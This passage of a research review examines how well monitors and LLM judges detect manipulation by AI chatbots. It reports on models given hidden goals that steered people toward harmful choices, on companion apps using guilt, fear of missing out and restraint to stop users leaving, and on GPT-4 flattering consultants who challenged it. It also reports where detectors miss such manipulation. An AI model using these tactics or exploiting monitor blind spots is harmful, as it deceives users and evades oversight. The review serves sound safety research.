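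Detecting exploitation is also easier than identifying who is responsible for it. When the business had told the assistant to hide its goal, the detectors still recognised exploitative replies about as well as before, but their AUROC for telling whether an instruction had caused the push fell to between 53% and 61%. Training on several kinds of instruction raised it to 84% for models that the detectors hadn't seen. A regulator who wants to penalise the business needs to know whether an instruction caused the push, but a monitor that only has to warn the customer doesn't.

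On the set where 9% of replies were exploitative, the detectors caught about two-thirds of the exploitative replies, and about two-thirds of the replies they flagged were exploitative (their precision). If only 1% of replies were exploitative, the same error rates would lower precision to about 16%.

### Benchmarks built from lists of tactics

Other researchers start with a list of manipulative tactics and have a judge look for each one. *CogManip* lists 15, including false urgency. Isolation is part of "dependency", which covers disparaging outside help but also withholding solutions and prolonging the conversation. The list does not include demands for secrecy.

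The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, mostly written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and screened by people. In each one, an assistant receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talks for four turns to GPT-4o, which plays the user. A version of GPT-4o also scores each tactic from 0 to 10.

Across 13 models, the average score was below 1 for false urgency and between 2 and 3 for dependency. The highest scores, above 3, were for flattery or excessive empathy and for two ways of hiding an agenda behind apparent neutrality or agreement. If the scores are right, a monitor that looked only for urgency, isolation and secrecy would miss most of the manipulation by these models.

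But the judge had instructions that encouraged it to find manipulation, including that one extra sentence of empathy can be manipulation and that it must not give a zero lightly. It also read the model's private reasoning, where the model had to include its strategy for reaching the goal. A monitor might not see that reasoning.

To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the dialogues. Adjusted for how harshly each person marked, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.46. That is clearly better than chance, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores.

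The closest thing to a harmless comparison is an experiment in which researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores fell by 1.4 points for dependency and 1.0 for emotional blackmail, but rose for vagueness and pretended neutrality. The researchers suggest that the model was just being more cautious, which would mean the judge scored caution as manipulation.

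The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept to its own view. Simulated users resisted less where dependency and false urgency scored higher (correlations of −0.73 and −0.59). This is weak evidence that the tactics work on people, because the same judge gave both ratings and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses.

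*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 401 harmful replies by type of harm instead of by tactic. False urgency appears under two of the seven types, harm to autonomy and emotional harm, but isolation and secrecy appear under none. Some of the replies, such as advice on surviving a jump from the third storey, aren't manipulative in the sense used here.

The experts who labelled the replies agreed least about harm to autonomy (a kappa of 0.58, against 0.68 overall). The six language models tested were also least accurate in this category, averaging 71%, compared with 84% for physical harm. This may be a weakness in the models, or the category may be hard to define. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash called a reply about a rewards programme with tight deadlines "borderline acceptable" because some urgency can motivate people. Asif and colleagues count that as a failure,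 but whether it was one depends on what the deadlines were for, so a monitor needs to check their purpose.

The study can't show how often the models would raise false alarms. Every harmful reply came with a safe alternative, but the researchers asked the models to classify only the harmful ones, so a model that called everything harmful would get a perfect score on their main measure.

### Judges with and without a definition

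*Unknown Unknowns* measures false alarms. It defines ten kinds of hidden intention, including fake authority, covert advertising and emotional manipulation. The researchers set up two small models to show each kind on certain topics and behave normally on others, which produced 4,000 answers, about half with a hidden intention. The definition of emotional manipulation mentions urgency, but the test answers in that category made people feel guilty about food or work. No category covers isolation or secrecy.

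The researchers first trained simple classifiers on embeddings of the questions and answers. The classifiers did well on familiar topics but badly on new ones. For example, one trained to detect needless refusals to discuss pizza could miss the same behaviour when the topic was plants. F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate, fell below 0.15 out of 1 in several categories. The classifiers also flagged normal answers that resembled manipulative ones.

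LLM judges performed better, especially when the prompt defined the kind of manipulation to look for. The last column of the table applies the precision formula to the rates measured without that definition, assuming that 1% of answers have a hidden intention.

| Judge | False positives, with definition | Missed, with definition | False positives, without | Missed, without | Precision at a 1% base rate, without |
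|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% | 1% |

Without a definition, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative answers. Even with the right definition, only about 8% of the answers GPT-4.1 flagged would be manipulative at the same base rate. The researchers had made the manipulation obvious and confined it to single answers, so subtler cases would probably be harder to detect.

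Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer meant to show one hidden intention, or none, could contain another by accident. Such accidents can't explain the misses.

These results give some support for using a monitor that looks for a few well-defined signs. When GPT-4.1 received all ten definitions at once, it missed only 9% of the manipulative answers, but its false positive rate rose to 29%, nearly three times the rate with the single relevant definition. Checking for each sign separately might not lower the overall false positive rate. If a judge model checked for three signs separately, with a 10% false positive rate for each and independent errors, it would flag 27% of harmless answers at least once.

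### Rude language and manipulation

Earlier detectors were misled by cruder surface features. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, used GPT-4 Turbo to search film scripts for manipulative dialogue. They read 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged and judged 914 to be false alarms. Dartmouth, where the researchers worked, reported that language models, especially small ones, tended to mistake foul or generally toxic language for manipulation. Training on existing collections of toxic language didn't help.

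Later researchers have tried to use more natural conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses conversations from reality shows, with several speakers and a balance of manipulative and harmless exchanges. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation and Distillation* (2025) draws 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including hesitations and interruptions. Both still cover people manipulating each other, often during arguments, whereas the assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested could be exploitative while staying polite.

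*Unknown Unknowns* illustrates emotional manipulation by a public chatbot with an answer in which Grok 3 insulted a user who had ordered a large pizza. The insult might well make someone feel guilty, but it is hard to say what Grok 3 was steering the user towards.

A small experiment in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that misleading framing and missing facts may be better signs of manipulation than urgency, isolation and secrecy. Researchers told some models to persuade honestly and others to manipulate. A judge that didn't know which was which noticed these signs and consistently rated the second group as more manipulative. But the experiment used only one small scenario, and detection rates varied from run to run.

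### The missing harmless cases

None of these studies tests a detector on all three markers.

| Study | Urgency | Isolation | Secrecy | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Only as a move to a private channel | No | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Only if tied to the customer's circumstance | Only if tied to the customer's circumstance | No | Sales talk and neutral advice |
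| *CogManip* | Yes | Part of dependency | No | None |
| Asif and colleagues | Part of two types of harm | No | No | Written, but not used to test the models |
| *Unknown Unknowns* | In a definition, but not in the test answers | No | No | About half of the answers |

Language models wrote most of the texts, usually under instructions to manipulate or to reach a hidden goal. Such texts may be more uniform than manipulation that a model learns in training without anyone asking for it. Jiang and colleagues' detectors worked on replies from models made by companies that were absent from the detectors' training data, which suggests that the detectors hadn't just learned one model's style. They also worked when the instructions differed from those in the training data, for example when the assistant was told to hide its goal. But all of these instructions still gave the assistant a goal to push.

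The labels in *CogManip* have a related weakness, because the judge and the human markers worked from the same 15 definitions. Their agreement shows at most that they applied the list in a similar way. If the list leaves out secrecy, both will leave it out. In *Unknown Unknowns*, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.89 when it was given the category that the researchers had planted and 0.77 when it wasn't, which gives an idea of how much a shared list can raise a detector's score.

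The most important omission is harmless texts with a real deadline or a good reason for secrecy. Even the sales talk in Jiang and colleagues' study doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers didn't check which replies contained a deadline or whether it was real. In one reply that the study labels exploitative, the assistant told a customer short of money that financing would let them "lock in the lower package rate today", but the reply doesn't show whether that rate would still be available the next day.

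Researchers could adapt the study's method of changing one sentence and keeping the reply the same. For example, the bond offer could really close at six in one version of a conversation and stay open until the 30th in the other. In another pair, the person the chatbot says not to tell could be the guest at a surprise party in one version and the user's accountant in the other. A detector that reacts to the words "today" or "don't tell" would do no better than chance on such pairs. A detector that can use the relevant facts would do better, provided the conversation contains them.

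## Whether the markers track influence in experiments with people

A detector can correctly find a tactic in a message that influenced nobody. To learn whether tactics matter, researchers have had people talk to a model with a hidden goal and measured whether the participants changed their minds. Many did, but telling the model to use manipulative tactics often made no clear difference. The experiments provide less evidence about the three structural markers, with some results on urgency and on a tactic loosely related to isolation, but none on secrecy demands.

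### A hidden goal, with and without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to make three imaginary decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product, for example, was cheap to buy but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

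One version of GPT-4o had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden goal. Its instructions offered 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good option. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Moved to a harmful option (financial) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | Users who mentioned signs of a hidden motive (financial) | Users who mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional) |
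|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The study's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful version, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the hidden goal. In both sets of figures, a hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and adding the list did not increase them further.

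These results don't show that a goal is enough without any tactics. The second version lacked only the list of tactics, and still received the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before replying. The groups were also too small to rule out that the list added ten percentage points or more in financial decisions, where the percentages are consistent with about 114 decisions for each manipulative version. Changes in people's ratings of the options, a finer measure, suggest that the list helped the model in financial decisions and hindered it in emotional ones.

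When GPT-4o had the list, it rarely chose urgency. Sabour and colleagues found urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It tried to make the user feel good far more often, in 29.8% and 45.8% of replies respectively. People moved to a harmful option in 60% of the conversations about purchases. Conversations averaged about 11 turns, so at most about a third of those about purchases can have contained any urgency. A monitor that looked only for urgency would therefore have missed nearly half of these harmful moves, and probably more.

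The list may also have made participants more likely to suspect the model. More of them mentioned a hidden motive, without being asked about one, when the model had the list. In the financial group, though, the percentages correspond to 5 and 11 people out of 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The same comparison with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger version of this comparison in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant discussed public policy, finance or health. In the policy discussions, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that might leave them groggy and a slower, gentler one.

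About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to the model for at least five turns. In the "non-explicit" version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the "explicit" version, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the model or cards favoured. They counted it as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in that direction. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

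| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Instructing the model to use cues made a statistically significant difference in three of the six rows, namely strengthened views in finance and both outcomes in health. In health, the model without that instruction did no better than the cards and slightly worse at strengthening views.

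The researchers also let people take actions that seemed to have real consequences. Depending on the topic, they could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. None of the six comparisons between the two versions of the model showed a significant difference in these actions.

Manipulative cues may not explain the health result, though it looks like the best evidence that they work. Participants rated the explicit version as more knowledgeable in health (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful (3.2 against 2.7). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would have made the conversation dull. If the extra instructions made the model livelier, that alone could have made it more persuasive.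 The researchers didn't count cues in the health or finance conversations, so nobody can check whether people who met more of them changed their minds more often.

### Counting the cues

In the public policy conversations, an LLM judge looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- othering and maligning (setting a group apart and disparaging or unfairly blaming it)
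- pressure to conform
- doubt in the user's own perception
- doubt in environment, meaning doubt about what other people or institutions tell the user

"Doubt in environment" is the closest of these to isolation, but it is broader because it covers doubts about a newspaper as well as doubts about a sister. The definition of "false urgency" doesn't require the deadline to be false.

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the explicit version and 8.8% from the non-explicit one. So the instruction to use cues more than tripled the share of replies containing them, but didn't clearly change people's views, petition signing or donations. An effect is still possible, because with just over 500 people in each group, the gap between 49% and 46% in flipped views is compatible with a true gap of nearly ten points.

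The cue rates are also uncertain. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by academics who study manipulation and influence. Akbulut and colleagues then tested it on harder replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Its accuracy fell to 57% on this set, which had no obvious negatives. When it flagged a reply, the human labels agreed 70% of the time. On a few of the hard replies, the experts agreed slightly with the judge (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and not at all with laypeople (−0.05). The experts may have noticed things that laypeople missed, but so little agreement also suggests that the definitions don't settle many borderline cases.

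Most experiments on manipulation lack honest conversations, but this study simulated some. The researchers had a second model play the participant and told the first model only to help the participant reach a decision. The judge found a cue in 1.9% of the first model's replies, compared with 22.3% when that model had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was also told to use cues. At these rates, if one reply in 100 came from a model with a hidden goal and no instructions about cues, and the rest were honest, about 11% of flagged replies would come from the model with the hidden goal.

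"Doubt in environment" made up a larger share of the cues in the helpful conversations than in the steered ones. This is a problem for a monitor that treats such doubt as a sign of isolation. A model helping someone think about a policy may have good reason to question a statistic or a news report.

### Which cues went with changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or doubt in environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as signing the petition.

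The study reports no significant association for false urgency. The researchers tested only cues that occurred more than 100 times, so urgency was either too rare to test or had no clear relationship with the outcomes. It would be a strange tactic in these conversations, because there is no deadline for forming an opinion about high-speed rail. The result is therefore little evidence about urgency in settings such as the sale of a savings bond, where there can be a deadline.

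The associations that did appear are hard to interpret, because the model chose when to use each cue. It may have appealed to fear or guilt more often with people who resisted its arguments, which would make those cues look ineffective even if they worked. The positive result for doubt in environment may partly reflect one of the American policies, ending federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model arguing for that policy would be likely to question whether people should trust the broadcasters, and a judge might count this as doubt in environment when it is part of the argument. If people were also easier to persuade on that policy than on others, the cue would appear effective.

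To find out whether a cue changes people's minds, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by telling the model to cast doubt on other sources in a random half of the conversations and changing nothing else. The explicit version comes close to this, but its instructions covered several cues at once.

### Participants with nobody to ask

If the argument for structural markers is right, manipulators will use them when the target could otherwise check their claims. Participants in these experiments had little chance to check. Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window, because the charities in the policy task were invented and a quick search would have exposed them. Sabour and colleagues had people make imaginary choices among unnamed products, which nobody could look up.

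In both cases, people decided as soon as the conversation ended. A model didn't need to invent a deadline, since the experiment already had one, and it had no reason to discourage people from consulting relatives, who weren't there. The low rate of urgency in Sabour and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do over a week in which the user could talk to their bank or family. It is better evidence about quick decisions that people make alone with a chatbot, which are common enough, and it suggests that in those decisions a model with a hidden goal can do considerable harm without much urgency. A hidden goal also differs from a secrecy demand, because a model can hide its goal without asking the user to keep quiet.

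A model can also change minds by giving people information. Hackenburg et al. (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its replies were. Tailoring the argument to the person and using a larger model mattered less, as Akbulut and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

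A reply full of accurate, relevant facts is rational persuasion, and a monitor should not flag it even if it changes many minds. If the facts are false or carefully selected, the reply may be manipulative even if it doesn't hurry anyone or discourage them from asking a friend, and a monitor that looked only for the three markers would miss such a reply.

### Detecting a tactic and predicting its effect

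*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors' scores directly with changes in people's beliefs. The 1,035 participants, recruited in the US and UK, each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a benign hidden goal or no hidden goal, and in some conversations it also had the user's personal details.

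The researchers then took prompts from four earlier frameworks for judging manipulation, deception or persuasion, including *MentalManip*, and had GPT-4o use them to give every conversation nine scores. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, none distinguishable from zero. The ninth, a rating of the model's overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

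The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating. The predicted changes in rating correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. This may not be enough to conclude that the detectors miss manipulation and should be replaced by models that predict its effects.

But the two groups of models had different information and different targets. The predictors received the person's first rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. Shen and colleagues don't report how well the first rating alone would have predicted the change. The predictors were also scored on the direction of the change, while the main test of the detectors used only its size. The persuasiveness rating's correlation with the change was 0.095 when both direction and size counted.

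Even the best predictor wasn't very precise. Its typical error (root mean square) was 20 points, while guessing the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22, the standard deviation of the changes.

More importantly, the detectors were built to answer a different question. They judge whether a conversation contains manipulation, deception or persuasion, and the test asked how far the listener's belief moved. A perfect detector could do badly on that test. Suppose half of a set of conversations are manipulative, a detector labels every one correctly, and manipulation moves beliefs by *d* standard deviations more than honest conversation does. The correlation between the labels and the belief change is then

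*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

The correlation is only 0.24 for a medium-sized effect of *d* = 0.5, and 0.10 for a small effect of 0.2. If manipulation has no effect on average, the correlation is zero even though the detector has made no mistakes. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, such a detector measures process harm, which can occur even if the person's beliefs don't change. Using only the size of the change also means that someone who recoils from a pushy chatbot counts the same as someone who follows its advice.

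A predictor of belief change also isn't a manipulation detector. If a chatbot used good evidence to talk someone out of a reckless investment, an accurate predictor would predict a large change. Three of the four predictors did about equally well whatever kind of goal the model had, so their predictions don't depend on anything peculiar to manipulation. A company that used them to monitor its chatbot would flag good advice that changed users' minds along with manipulation.

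Shen and colleagues knew which conversations had a harmful hidden goal, so they could have run a more relevant test of whether the detectors gave those conversations higher scores. They report only the comparison with belief change. A low correlation with belief change could occur whether the detectors are good or useless, so the weak results of detectors elsewhere are a better reason to doubt them.

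The study also provides little evidence about structural markers. Its list of 17 manipulative tactics includes scarcity but not isolation or secrecy. Isolation appears only in one of the model's possible hidden goals, which was to make the user rely on it emotionally and to play down support from other people.

### Telling users about tactics as they happen

If a detector finds a tactic, it could warn the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built an interface that does this and tested it on 488 people in the US (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). Everyone talked to a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite that was steering them towards a harmful belief, using the same list of 17 tactics. For example, the model might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices.

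After the model's third reply, the interface, called DISARM, showed 238 of the participants a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then added a small label to each reply that contained a tactic, classing the tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what hidden goal it might serve. An earlier version also kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the researchers dropped the panel because people in a pilot study rarely used it and found it overwhelming.

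Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the model was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. After adjustment for differences between topics, DISARM reduced the shift by about 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16). People who saw the warnings also trusted the model's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice (3.2 against 4.2).

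The effect is large, but naming the tactics may not have caused it. DISARM also told people that the chatbot could be manipulative and suggested what it was trying to achieve, and either message alone might have produced the effect. No group saw only a general warning. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind after learning that a chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

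No group talked to an honest chatbot, so the study can't show how people would respond to false alarms. If DISARM put the same labels on good advice, people might reject that too. The results hint at wider distrust. By the end of the study, people who had used DISARM were less likely than before to think that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind (down 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 in the other group). By then, the researchers had told both groups that the model was manipulating them.

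Before each reply, the model wrote a plan that stated which tactic it would use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan rather than from the text of the reply. This is the biggest obstacle to using DISARM elsewhere. A company might be able to read such plans in its own model, if the model wrote them honestly, but an outside monitor could not.

Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). An LLM classifier hardly agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11), so they abandoned it. The choice of labels may be part of the difficulty, since flattery, hope and an appeal to status can all occur in one friendly sentence. Urgency, isolation and secrecy might be easier to label consistently, but nobody tried this in these experiments.

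The researchers also sorted the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. About 40% continued the conversation without pushback, and 28% disputed what the model had said. Fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who pushed back less moved further towards the model's goal, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

Only 21 messages, about 1%, asked for sources or proof. One user wrote, "Provide citations." A monitor that looked most closely at what the model wrote after a user tried to check something, as suggested earlier, would have had few such replies to examine in these conversations, even though every user had an interface designed to make them suspicious. It might not have found much in those replies either, because the model was instructed to back off whenever a user resisted.

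## What has been seen in chatbots in public use

In the experiments, researchers told the models to steer people. Other researchers have studied commercial chatbots as released, and most of the manipulation they found involved no urgency, isolation or secrecy. The clearest examples of isolation and secrecy come from lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT discouraged teenagers from confiding in others.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

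Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or adverts, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first searched real conversations for 60 farewell expressions to see whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People used at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations from two newer sources. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

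They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The next message was a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "It's time for me to head out", and the researchers recorded the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times per app, starting afresh each time so that the chatbot couldn't draw on earlier chats. The study's abstract calls these 1,200 exchanges "real farewells", although the goodbyes were scripted and only the replies came from real apps.

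Two of the researchers read the replies, settled on six kinds of manipulation, and coded each reply. Their codes matched almost perfectly, though agreement is easier for people who wrote the categories together. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps; with Flourish included, it would be 31%.

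That is far above the 8.8% of replies in which Akbulut and colleagues found a cue when Gemini had only a hidden goal. But the two studies used different lists of cues, and an app's maker has the most reason to pressure users when they are saying goodbye.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Nearest marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | None |
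| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | None |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | Urgency, loosely |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | Urgency |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | Isolation, very loosely |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | None |

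The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Fear of missing out fits best, as a form of urgency. The example implies that the user will lose something by leaving, though the chatbot could say it tomorrow. In pressure to respond, the chatbot demands an answer now but sets no deadline. In restraint, it keeps the user from going anywhere, including to other people, but doesn't turn the user against anyone who could give advice. None of the tactics involved a demand for secrecy. A monitor that counted only fear of missing out would have caught 58 of the 374 manipulative replies. Counting all three tactics would have raised that to 182 at most, just under half.

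The markers fit poorly because these chatbots mostly aren't making claims that somebody else could check. Their replies are more like nagging, which stops working once the user leaves, so they make leaving harder. A monitor could have a separate rule for replies that resist a user's attempt to end the conversation.

A big advantage of such a rule is that goodbyes are easy to find and manipulation seems to be common just after them. If a judge had the same error rates on these five apps as GPT-4.1 had in *Unknown Unknowns* with the right definition, about 84% of the replies it flagged would be manipulative. The judge might do worse in practice, since people also say "You're leaving already?" out of friendliness.

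Nobody outside the companies knows why the chatbots replied this way. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast with Flourish as support for the view that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, but the apps also differ in other ways. On three of them, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might beg anyone to stay. A company may have trained its chatbot to hold on to users, or the underlying model may have learned clingy dialogue from fiction, but the reply a monitor sees would be the same in both cases.

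### Staying longer without enjoying it more

De Freitas and colleagues assigned five of their six tactics at random, whereas the experiments on hidden goals didn't vary cues one at a time. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of the five tactics, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

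After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After the fear-of-missing-out reply, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds and sent 0.9 to 1.6 messages. All five tactics differed significantly from the neutral farewell.

These are large increases over a very small baseline. Participants were also leaving because the study told them to, which may have made it easier to stay. Each tactic was a single fixed sentence, so the results may partly reflect its wording. For example, "What is it?" is a natural reply to "I want to say one more thing."

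The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of the five tactics. In the fear-of-missing-out group, everyone showed curiosity. Across the groups, 43% answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving, so many of the extra messages came from people still trying to leave. In questionnaires, too, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither result.

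A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that appeals to fear of missing out worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. A romance-baiting scammer may need weeks to build trust, but the scammer is after the victim's savings, while Jessie's messages were meant only to keep people chatting for another minute.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one short exchange with an invented companion app. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, which gives some support to the researchers' categories. Restraint and emotional neglect also made them more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out, the tactic that held people longest, had no significant effect on any of these, so a company that relied on complaints would probably overlook it. It is also the tactic closest to urgency,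 so monitoring for urgency might catch something that users let pass.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

In the companion apps, the model resisted when users tried to leave. In a study of management consultants, users stayed and questioned the model's work, and it mostly argued back. Steven Randazzo and colleagues published that study as *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and two articles about it give different numbers of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244, all from Boston Consulting Group. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so the figures would be compatible if they were among 244 participants.

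The consultants had to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged each exchange and classified the model's persuasive tactics. When consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it added statistics that supported its first answer. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, further arguments and attempts at rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also mentions that GPT-4 produced large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants hadn't requested.

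A monitor looking for the three markers would probably have flagged nothing, because none of the reported tactics sets a deadline, steers the consultant away from colleagues or asks for silence. The flood of data does make the work slower to verify, but that is nearly the opposite of hurrying the user. Blocking a check was unnecessary because the consultants were checking GPT-4's answer by asking it more questions. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having a second model criticise the first one's output.

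Not all of this was necessarily manipulation. Giving more reasons for a sound conclusion is rational persuasion, even if there are irritatingly many of them. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that as a business student he might have defended his approach too. He also points out that the model was GPT-4 from 2023. Later models may respond differently when challenged.

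The study suggests that a monitor could also check whether a good objection ever changes the model's conclusion. This would be harder to automate than looking for a deadline, because the monitor would have to recognise a good objection.

### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

De Freitas and colleagues simulated their test users, and the consultants were working on a set exercise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers used Clio, a tool that has language models summarise and group conversations so that researchers needn't read users' messages.

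They rated each conversation for its potential to "disempower" the user in any of three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** the user could come away with false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the model.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

The most common severe risk was the potential for reality distortion, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

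These are not rates of manipulation, because a user can rely heavily on a model without being encouraged to. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of every romantic message and sent it more or less unchanged. The ratings also concern potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. The researchers found some signs of actual harm, including users who regretted sending messages that the model had written.

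In the pattern closest to isolation, the assistant declared someone in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The headline rates don't separate this pattern from others. A separate rate would still mix good advice with bad, because the assistant had heard only one side and some of these people presumably were abusive. A counsellor may rightly tell someone who is being abused to keep a plan private.

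Suppose harmful isolation occurred in one conversation in 1,000. A judge with the error rates *Unknown Unknowns* reports for GPT-4.1 would then be right about fewer than 1% of the conversations it flagged, compared with 84% of the replies to goodbyes it flagged. Even a classifier that caught every such conversation and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 2,000 would overstate the rate, because about a third of the conversations it flagged would be harmless.

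For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. If an assistant disparaged a user's friends a little each week, the pattern might never stand out in this data.

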